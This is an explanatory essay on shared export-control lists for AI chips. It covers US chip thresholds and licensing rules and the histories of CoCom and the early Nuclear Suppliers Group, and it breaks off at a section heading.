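# Shared export-control lists for AI chips, and whether such agreements survive a member breaking them

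## What a shared export-control list is and how it applies to AI chips

An export control is a rule that forbids firms from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Under a shared export-control list, several countries would adopt the same list of chips and chip components that need a licence, the same list of countries to which exports are restricted, or both.

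*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a long survey of ways to police an AI treaty, briefly describes a shared export-control list. Members of the agreement would keep a common list of countries to which export controls on AI chips and their major components apply. A firm that wanted to ship to a listed country would need, in effect, a licence from an international authority. If no authority had decided on an export, the default could be to allow or disallow it, depending on the risk. Scher and Thiergart warn that it looks difficult to make such an agreement robust against a country that later decides to break it. They offer little argument for this because they treat enforcement as outside their scope.

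They are interested in export controls because an inspection system needs the cooperation of every government with a large stock of AI chips, and there will be fewer such governments if export controls have kept the chips in a few countries.

### Four things that states can share

A "shared list" can mean very different arrangements, because an export-control system has four parts and states can share any of them without the others. The item list uses technical thresholds to define the goods, software and technology that need a licence. The destination list sets out the countries to which the requirement applies, or for which a government waives it. The licensing policy determines whether officials presume approval, presume denial, or judge each application on its merits. The fourth part is the licensing decision, which approves or refuses a particular shipment.

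Two American rules from 2026 show that these parts can change separately. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the American system, changed its licensing policy for China. For chips at or below the level of Nvidia's H200, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because firms are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal.

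In November BIS changed the destination list, and exporters of AI chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which lawfully exported chips reach users or countries that have no licence for them.

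Governments are least willing to give up the licensing decision. In most existing arrangements, members share a list but each decides alone on every licence, which specialists call national discretion. This greatly narrows what counts as a breach. Suppose two states share only an item list. If one refuses every application to ship listed chips to a certain country and the other grants every one, both have complied with the agreement, even though the chips reach that country. With a common destination list, exporters in both states must at least apply for a licence, but one government can still grant what the other refuses. A generous licence becomes a breach only when members also share a licensing policy or hand the decision to a common body.

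Scher and Thiergart describe a version with a common destination list and a common decision, made through the international authority. For the item list, they use the American definition of an AI chip for simplicity. That is sensible in a survey, but in a real treaty it would mean that one member wrote the list all the others had to enforce.

### How American law defines an AI chip

The American item list, the Commerce Control List, gives each entry a code. The two codes that matter most for AI are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Both entries apply regardless of a product's name. Graphics processors, Google's tensor processing units and custom designs all fall under 3A090 if their performance is high enough.

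The main yardstick is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP. BIS adopted it in October 2023 in place of an earlier measure, the bit length times the number of operations per second. Exporters had complained that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent meaning for the word. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the agency conceded the point and published a formula that it had worked out with its technical advisers:

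TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can in theory perform. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and a neural network's arithmetic consists largely of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's figure for operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies.

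Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length roughly cancels this out. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which contains the text of 3A090 as of February 2025, gives the example of a chip that reaches the threshold of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

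Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the American formula counts only dense ones. Members of a shared list would have to copy details like this exactly. If 4,800 were the only threshold, and Japan counted sparse operations while South Korea did not, a chip with a dense TPP of 3,000 would score 6,000 in Japan and need a licence there, but Korean firms could export it without one.

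TPP alone would leave an easy way round the control, since a buyer could order a larger number of small chips, each just under the line. The entry therefore has another measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. (A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) The two measures combine as follows in the 2025 text:

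| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its dies measure 270 square millimetres or less. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside 3A090 entirely if their TPP is below 4,800.

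Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows how closely a designer can work to these numbers. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, on a die of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It misses the 2,400 line by 32 points and the 3.2 line by about a tenth, and so falls under neither entry. The same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have put it on the list. A firm can, in other words, stay off the list by using more silicon than it needs. (The United States imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.)

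The H20 does have higher memory bandwidth than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against roughly 3,350, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. TPP doesn't take memory into account. BIS partly made up for this in its January 2026 licensing policy, which allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

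Entry 4A090 extends the control from chips to the computers that contain them. One commenter on the American rules objected that a single listed chip would bring a whole civilian computer under control. BIS kept the rule because exporters could otherwise avoid 3A090 by installing the chip in a computer before shipping it. The agency did limit the entry to general-purpose computers, which excludes network routers and DNA sequencers. Both entries go by the performance of a single chip, so even a large quantity of chips just below the thresholds needs no licence under either entry.

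### One application, from order to resale

Suppose a server maker in Texas has an order from a cloud company in Malaysia for 200 servers, each with eight H100s. The exporter first has to establish whether American rules cover the servers. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, those rules cover everything on American soil and every item of American origin, wherever it is. Servers in a Texas warehouse are therefore covered, and their chips put them on the item list. Malaysia has been on the destination list since 19 November 2026, although Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with a parent company in the United States.

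Whether an export needs a licence depends on the buyer's headquarters as well as the delivery address. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) restated that the licence requirement applies to any buyer whose head office or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of states under an arms embargo, which includes China. If the cloud company had been a Chinese subsidiary, the server maker would have needed a licence under this rule, which dates from November 2023, regardless of Malaysia's status.

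So the exporter files an application, which as of August 2026 had to state the total TPP of each item. For 1,600 H100s, that is about 25.3 million. Under BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, officials check that the exporter has classified the goods correctly, and return the application if the sale needs no licence. Otherwise they approve it, give notice that they intend to deny it, or refer it to the other departments that review applications, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency panel. According to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, the panel's chair decides on average within 14 days of the deadline for the departments' recommendations, and a department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher committee. BIS must resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days.

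The departments of a single government need an appeals process with a deadline, and with the President making the final decision, to settle their disagreements. An international licensing authority would have a harder time, because governments would disagree in the same way and no one above them could settle the dispute.

The licensing policy determines what officials look for. Under the American rule of January 2026, an exporter who wants case-by-case review for a sale of H200s to China must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. Total H200 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every batch before it is shipped, and the applicant must provide a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Other chip-making states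 would be unlikely to adopt the supply conditions unchanged, because they put American customers first, so a shared licensing policy could not simply copy the American one.

American export rules still apply after delivery. If the Malaysian company resells the servers to a buyer in China, that is a re-export and needs a new licence from Washington. The policy is stricter than for a direct sale. BIS reviews an H200 case by case if it goes to China from the United States, but presumes denial if the same chip goes from Malaysia. Building the chips into a foreign-made product seldom avoids the rules. They generally cover such a product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Cuba, and chips account for much of the price of an AI server.

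Until November 2026 the company could more simply have left the servers in Malaysia and rented them to customers in China over the internet. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The agency reaffirmed that view in 2014. Now the exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. That is about 758 H100s, a little under half of the Malaysian order. BIS (2026) presented the change as aligning the rules on remote access with those on physical shipment.

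### The foreign direct product rule

The example began in Texas, but most AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese firm could assemble the servers and ship them directly to Malaysia. The United States covers such sales with its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

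For AI chips, the rule has a product test and a destination test. A chip meets the product test if it reaches the 3A090 thresholds and either is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant with a major component, such as a key machine, that is a direct product of American technology. The leading chip factories all use American machines, so in practice their AI chips meet this test. The destination test covers the whole world. BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster considers the decision to keep it a major development.

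American rules apply worldwide, but they do not require a licence for every sale. A sale from Taiwan to Japan falls under these rules, but the seller needs a licence only if they require one for Japan or for that particular buyer or use.

A parallel rule applies to chip-making equipment. It covers only machines bound for Macau and the D:5 countries, but its product test is easier to meet because a listed machine need contain only one integrated circuit from a plant with qualifying American equipment. A modern machine without such a circuit would be hard to find.

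These rules let the United States impose its own list on firms in countries that have made no agreement, but BIS has also given other governments a reason to adopt the list themselves. For one class of lithography machine, used to print circuit patterns on silicon, American rules cover foreign-made machines for advanced chip production however little American content they have. This stricter rule does not apply to machines from a country that has put that class on its own export-control list. If a government copies this part of the American list, its exporters therefore regain the ordinary allowance for American content.

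The foreign direct product rule can only partly substitute for agreement between countries. It depends on American technology staying in the supply chain, and a manufacturer who resents the rule has a motive to design that technology out. It also depends on information, and American officials cannot open a crate in a Malaysian port or search a company's books in Taipei without help from the local authorities, who have more reason to help when the law being enforced is their own.

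### The components and the countries that supply them

If a list covered only finished chips, a country could still buy the parts and machines to make its own. In 2023, when BIS defended its first AI chip rules, it said they aimed to control "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and China did not make. Four kinds of component fit that description.

Logic dies matter most. American firms, mainly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC fabricates nearly all of them. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States have comparable processes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants made cutting-edge AI chips in 2024, which is why they think new chips are much easier to track than the millions already in use.

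A factory may not know what kind of die it is making, or for whom, so the February 2025 text of the US rules requires a fabricator or packaging firm that exports an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a. An approved or authorised designer can overcome this presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. The fabricator or an approved packaging firm can also overcome it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For comparison, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the H100's count as 80 billion. In November 2026, BIS narrowed these options for chips from designers that it has neither approved nor authorised.

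High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Entry 3A090.c lists such memory if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. Stacks of the generation used in the H100 deliver several times that. The entry excludes memory already packaged with a processor, because the processor's own entry then applies. In the 2025 text, memory needed a licence only for Macau and the D:5 countries, while 3A090.a chips nominally needed one worldwide. One item list can therefore have several destination lists, and states that wanted to share both kinds of list would have to agree on them component by component.

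The supply of chip-making equipment is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate most of the other steps, such as depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. They want multilateral export controls on equipment, as on chips, to reduce the number of countries that inspectors have to cover.

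Design software comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and from Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States but has a German owner. Customs officers can count bus-sized lithography machines, but they can't see copies of a program crossing a border. The software is more useful for control as a basis for legal jurisdiction, because a chip that an engineer in Seoul designs with American software may count as a direct product of that software and so come under American jurisdiction.

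These suppliers are in so few countries that an agreement among the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cover nearly all advanced production outside China. Germany would be a useful sixth member because its firms supply ASML's optics and part of the design software. Having so few members makes a shared list far easier to negotiate than a treaty among a hundred states, but it also makes each member hard to replace. If the Netherlands left and ASML sold its EUV machines freely, the other members would have no rival machine to withhold and would have to rely on controlling whatever American parts and technology the Dutch machines contain.

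Ansari argues that the period in which so few firms dominate chip manufacturing is already ending. Export controls may shorten it further. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity to fill gaps in the market.

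## CoCom: a common Western embargo list, 1949 to 1994

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods that their firms could not freely sell to Communist countries. They worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris, where they also jointly decided whether to license sales of the most sensitive goods. If a British firm wanted to sell an embargoed machine tool to Poland, every other member had to consent. Although CoCom had no legal authority, this arrangement came close to the international licensing authority that Scher and Thiergart describe.

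CoCom had no basis in a treaty or an executive agreement. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research agency of the United States Congress, doubted that CoCom's founders had ever put their understanding in writing. Seven countries began work on 1 January 1950: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the listed goods, stayed outside as neutrals and cooperated when it suited them.

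The members wanted the arrangement to stay informal. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because governments would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments and the French would refuse to acknowledge it in public. Informality made enforcement weak. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, reports a permanent staff of about a dozen and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000. National police and courts could punish a firm that broke the rules, but CoCom could not punish a government.

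### What the members listed

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or reactors. Most of their work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. This list had three tiers. Members embargoed everything on International List I unless all of them agreed to an exception. They could sell goods on List II up to a fixed quantity. Goods on List III needed no permission, but the exporting government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale.

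CoCom never published its lists, so outsiders reconstructed them from members' national lists. By one such estimate, the embargo covered 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut the list from 265 items to 170 in 1954 and to 118 in July 1958. From the mid-1960s to 1976 it stayed at around 150. The United States always controlled more items nationally than the common list covered, and it pressed for longer common lists than its allies would accept.

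The members also loosened the requirement for joint approval over time. By the 1980s, according to Wrubel, each government could decide for itself whether to allow exports of about half of the goods on the industrial list, and only the more sensitive half still needed every member's consent.

### How a member obtained an exception

Suppose that in 1977 a French firm wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland. It applied to the French government, which put the request to CoCom if it favoured the sale. The other governments had 18 days to study the case. In Washington, the State Department passed it to a working group with members from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If the group's members disagreed, the case went to more senior officials, and then up one more level if they disagreed too. The national delegates met weekly in Paris to decide. If they reached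 no decision in time, the case came back automatically two weeks later, and after that the requesting government could allow further extensions a week at a time.

Approval had to be unanimous, and the goods stayed under embargo until it came, so a member could hold up a rival's sale by not answering. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that American officials withheld their opinion on more cases than other members did, and for longer. Some of these officials did not know there was a deadline. Other governments complained to GAO that the delays damaged their exporters' reputation as dependable suppliers.

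The Office of Technology Assessment reprinted these figures for the mid-1970s:

| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Over the four years CoCom refused 101 of 5,322 requests, or just under 2 per cent. The veto still mattered, because governments had little reason to submit requests they expected to lose. It was largely an American veto. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. It also made 42 per cent of all requests over the four years, and these counts show none of its own as refused. Part of the explanation is that American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for 63 per cent of the value of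 approved exceptions in 1977. French officials offered another explanation, that members blocked a sale until their own industry could offer the same product and then changed their minds.

Exceptions had once been rare. In 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that governments made them for the Soviet bloc only in very special circumstances or for trifling amounts (Hansard, *Exports to Soviet Bloc*). The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed that CoCom stop granting them, but the proposal had escape clauses. According to an interagency paper in the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, one clause covered items, such as a computer to regulate the flow of gas in a Soviet pipeline, that protected Western access to vital commodities.

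A government that lost a vote could still go ahead by declaring a national interest. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. Far more often, governments kept awkward cases away from CoCom. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with the other governments directly.

Wrubel retells a 1976 case that shows how this affected members who followed the rules. The Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then agreed because a French firm had already supplied similar machines. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sale, so CoCom had no official evidence that the Soviet Union could buy such presses elsewhere, and it turned down the American request.

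### Britain abandons the stricter list for China

From 1952 a separate China Committee, known as ChinCom, ran a tighter embargo on China than CoCom applied to the Soviet Union. The gap, which officials called the China differential, widened in 1954 when CoCom shortened the Soviet list but not the Chinese one. British firms could then sell some goods to the Soviet Union that they could not sell to China, although little prevented the Soviet Union from re-exporting them there.

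In late 1955, Britain proposed to remove some items from the China list unilaterally. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles (1955), warned the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that acting alone would bring "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure". Macmillan agreed to wait for talks in Washington.

Meanwhile, the allies used the exceptions procedure to get around the list. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, Kalijarvi (1957) told Dulles that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had grown from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. He recommended a compromise that would somewhat loosen controls on China and somewhat tighten those on the Soviet bloc. The United States was isolated by the time negotiators met in Paris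 in May 1957.

After three weeks of talks, Britain acted alone. On 30 May, Lloyd announced that it would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Goods embargoed for both stayed embargoed. The government would grant licences on request to export to China anything that British firms could already sell to the Soviet bloc without a licence, and would settle the quotas for other goods with its allies. Lloyd expected most members to follow, and the difference between the two sets of controls disappeared within the year.

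Britain faced almost no consequences. In June Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower that the break had caused little trouble in Congress or the press, and thanked him for helping to keep things quiet (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). Eisenhower had told reporters that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential. The stakes were also small, since the CIA estimated that relaxing the China controls to the Soviet level could save China about $35 million in prices and transport costs.

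Dulles correctly predicted that the China list would not survive the departure of one important member, but he was wrong about CoCom, which lasted another 37 years.

### The quarrel over the Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, West European firms were supplying equipment for a 3,000-mile pipeline that would carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. The Reagan administration opposed the project. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) reports that American officials feared Moscow could threaten allies who depended on its gas, and would spend the income on Western technology. European governments wanted to rely less on OPEC oil, and their metal and machinery industries badly needed the orders.

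After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban blocked General Electric's rotors, a crucial part of the compressors that French, German, Italian and British firms had agreed to deliver. But the French company Alsthom-Atlantique already held a licence to make them, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms that produced under American licences. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982) shows that the State Department had opposed such a step in February because it was still trying to win the allies over.

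The allies openly defied the ban. Britain invoked its Protection of Trading Interests Act, France ordered its firms to fulfil their contracts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt asked German firms to do the same, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire*. In August the freighter Borodine left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors, and Washington cut off American goods and technology to the two manufacturers, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire (Papers Past, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*). British, Italian and German firms suffered similar penalties. In November Reagan lifted all the measures. Margaret Thatcher welcomed this in Parliament and said that British companies had incurred heavy penalties for trying to fulfil existing contracts (Hansard, 1982).

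The Europeans had broken no CoCom rule, because the members had never agreed to embargo the equipment, though histories often count this among CoCom's crises. The United States had departed from the common list by trying to enforce a longer one on its allies' territory. In its formal protest, the European Community (1982) noted that Reagan had acted under section 6 of the Export Administration Act. That section covers foreign policy controls, while section 5 covers national security controls, which were CoCom's business.

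Like the later foreign direct product rule for AI chips, the June measure claimed jurisdiction over foreign goods because they were made with American technology. It failed partly because European firms already had the know-how. A chip factory in Taiwan is more exposed to such a rule than Alsthom-Atlantique was, because it needs a continuing supply of American parts, software and service.

CoCom continued its work during and after the quarrel. According to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, its members held a high-level meeting with a full agenda in 1983, and in 1985 they approved a revised list and agreed to review it continuously.

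### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The most damaging known breach, unlike the British decision and the European defiance, was committed secretly by companies. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Through a small Japanese trading company, it found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation, and Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. Under contracts from 1981, Toshiba Machine supplied four large milling machines and Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them.

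The machines could move along nine axes at once and so could cut very complex curves. CoCom's rules permitted the sale of a two-axis machine, so the Japanese application described a two-axis machine for an electric utility in Leningrad. Officials at MITI, Japan's trade ministry, didn't question it, and nobody noticed that the shipment didn't match the licence. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report that a ministry official had advised the company in writing on how to evade the rules. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, with five axes each, in 1984.

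CoCom had no inspectors who could have caught this, and Western intelligence agencies apparently missed it until 1985. According to the Japanese account, the trading company's man in Moscow asked for money to keep quiet, didn't get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to make up for it. Another estimate put the cost of adapting American detection equipment to the quieter submarines at potentially more than $10 billion. Japan disputed the damage. The Soviet navy had also made advances of its own, so nobody could say exactly how much the Japanese machines had contributed to making the submarines quieter.

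Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year from 22 May 1987 and arrested two of its employees. The parent company's chairman and president both resigned. The government raised the maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five and planned to increase the number of inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, prosecuted its manager, and began reviewing every export licence its parent company had received since 1970. It also proposed giving prosecutors ten years instead of two to bring a case. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies judged Japan's controls far more rigorous than they had ever been.

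Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. In the summer of 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from both parent companies and their affiliates for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that unilateral punishment would make allies less willing to take part in CoCom, and large American firms that bought Toshiba components lobbied hard against the ban. The 1988 trade act was milder. For three years it barred imports from the two subsidiaries that had made the sale, and it excluded the parent companies from federal contracts, with exceptions.

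According to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023), the inquiry in Norway also found that Kongsberg had been working with machine-tool makers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell sensitive equipment to the Soviet Union, and those countries' governments found still more offences when they investigated. Companies had thus been evading the embargo for some fifteen years while its members believed it was broadly working. In January 1988, the 16 members agreed to enforce the controls more strictly and to shorten the list, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

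### Why it lasted

American power is the simplest explanation for why allies cooperated with the embargo, but it does not fit the three and a half decades of cooperation after 1957. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. The United States never carried out the threat. When an ally shipped such goods, the president could certify that ending its aid would harm American security, and could cite CoCom's approval as grounds. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and Britain broke with the China list in 1957, which fits the explanation well.

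After the aid declined, the United States had other forms of leverage. Toshiba sold goods worth billions of dollars a year there, and Kongsberg had a contract to supply missiles to the American navy, so Japan and Norway had commercial reasons to act quickly in 1987. Washington had also used its economic weight in 1982, against several major allies at once, but had to retreat within five months. American pressure seems to have helped in 1987 because Japan and Norway already agreed that nine-axis machines should not go to Soviet shipyards and only had to enforce that rule. In 1982, Washington wanted the Europeans to adopt a rule they rejected.

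*Coercive Cooperation* (Martin, 1992) gives a more careful account of leadership, tested on 99 cases of economic sanctions and four detailed studies, one of them on the pipeline. An ally that gives up trade has to worry that the leading state will later change its mind and take the orders for itself. Martin argues that the leader's promise to keep the sanctions becomes credible when the leader accepts heavy costs of its own and works through an international institution. The pipeline dispute supports her argument. Reagan had ended the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, so he was asking European manufacturers to give up Soviet sales when he had just allowed American farmers to resume theirs. He also extended the sanctions without CoCom's agreement.

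The China differential is harder for her argument to explain. Britain abandoned it even though the United States had a total embargo on trade with China and there was a dedicated committee for the controls. One could reply that the Americans were giving up little trade, so their sacrifice proved little. In the Toshiba case, Congress retreated from the broader ban once American firms saw what it would cost them, but Japan still reformed its controls.

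Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, puts more weight on what the members were asked to control. He distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken an opponent's whole economy, from a strategic embargo on goods of military importance. The allies supported something like economic warfare for a few years around the Korean War, then insisted on the narrower aim. On this view, American leadership still mattered, but it meant proposing a list the allies could believe in and following it at home. By that standard, the many American requests for exceptions in the 1970s were a failure of leadership.

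His account best explains the two open disputes. Britain gave up controls on goods that it already sold to the Soviet Union and kept the rest. The Europeans defied a ban on equipment that they had never agreed to list, but went on enforcing the list they had. This argument is somewhat circular, because the list was short precisely where members had refused to make it longer. A bigger limitation is that a well-chosen list did not stop Toshiba Machine. Everyone agreed that the machines it sold belonged under embargo, and that agreement made them so valuable to the Soviet buyer. Selective lists made governments less tempted to break the rules openly but did not reduce the temptation for firms, and without inspection CoCom had little protection against firms that cheated.

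A shared fear of the Soviet Union explains why no government left CoCom after losing an argument. Each had its own reason to keep most of the embargo in place, whatever the others did. Officials whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed in Bonn and Paris complained at length about CoCom, but none of them questioned the need to keep weapons technology from Moscow. Fear alone cannot explain which goods the members would control, since in 1982 the United States and Western Europe faced the same Soviet Union and drew opposite conclusions about gas.

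The members' long cooperation doesn't prove that the embargo achieved much. Drezner (2000) reports that no statistical test had found sanctions more successful when more states joined in, and that several had found them less successful. But those tests are only loosely relevant to CoCom, because they mostly cover sanctions meant to force a concession, and CoCom's purpose was to withhold goods.

### The end in 1994

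CoCom's members first lost the threat they shared. In 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they accepted an American proposal to drop many industrial items from the list. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and in June 1992 CoCom set up a cooperation forum with the reforming states it had been embargoing. According to a British file summarised in Nonproarchive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), these countries would build their own export controls, and in return CoCom would relax its controls on them in stages and eventually remove them from its destination list.

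Once Russia was a possible partner, an organisation designed to keep technology from it made little sense. The United States was more dominant in the early 1990s than it had been for decades, but it also wanted a new arrangement, so CoCom's end is weak evidence of whether American power could have kept it going. The members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. They kept most of the controls in their national laws until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with a common list but no veto.

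## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: a supplier rule that members broke and waived

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a better guide than CoCom to how a shared list works among rivals. CoCom's members were all on one side of the Cold War, while the NSG has included both the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, since it began in 1975, and China joined in 2004. NSG members have also openly broken the group's main rule.

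On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device built with the help of Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied a research reactor without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had been in force since 1970, but India had not joined, and important suppliers such as France and West Germany were hesitant to ratify it. The United States therefore invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to private talks in London.

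Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show that these talks achieved less than Washington, London and Ottawa wanted. The three governments wanted to supply only countries that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities (full-scope safeguards), including any they had built themselves. In September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more that would follow if France did. France refused, and French officials said they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. The guidelines the group published in 1978 required safeguards on a supplier's exports, but not on the buyer's other nuclear facilities.

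The group then did not meet until 1991, and Pakistan benefited from the gap. In 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which control electric motors in lifts and other ordinary machines. Some high-frequency models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inverters were not on the common list, and the group had no meeting planned where Britain could propose adding them. Britain restricted their export under its own law in 1978, by which time Pakistan had working centrifuges, and asked the other manufacturing countries, one by one, to do the same.

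The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led the suppliers to start meeting again. France had by then decided to join the NPT, which removed the main obstacle to agreement. In April 1992 the members, now 27, adopted full-scope safeguards and a second list for dual-use goods.

### The two lists and the 1992 rule

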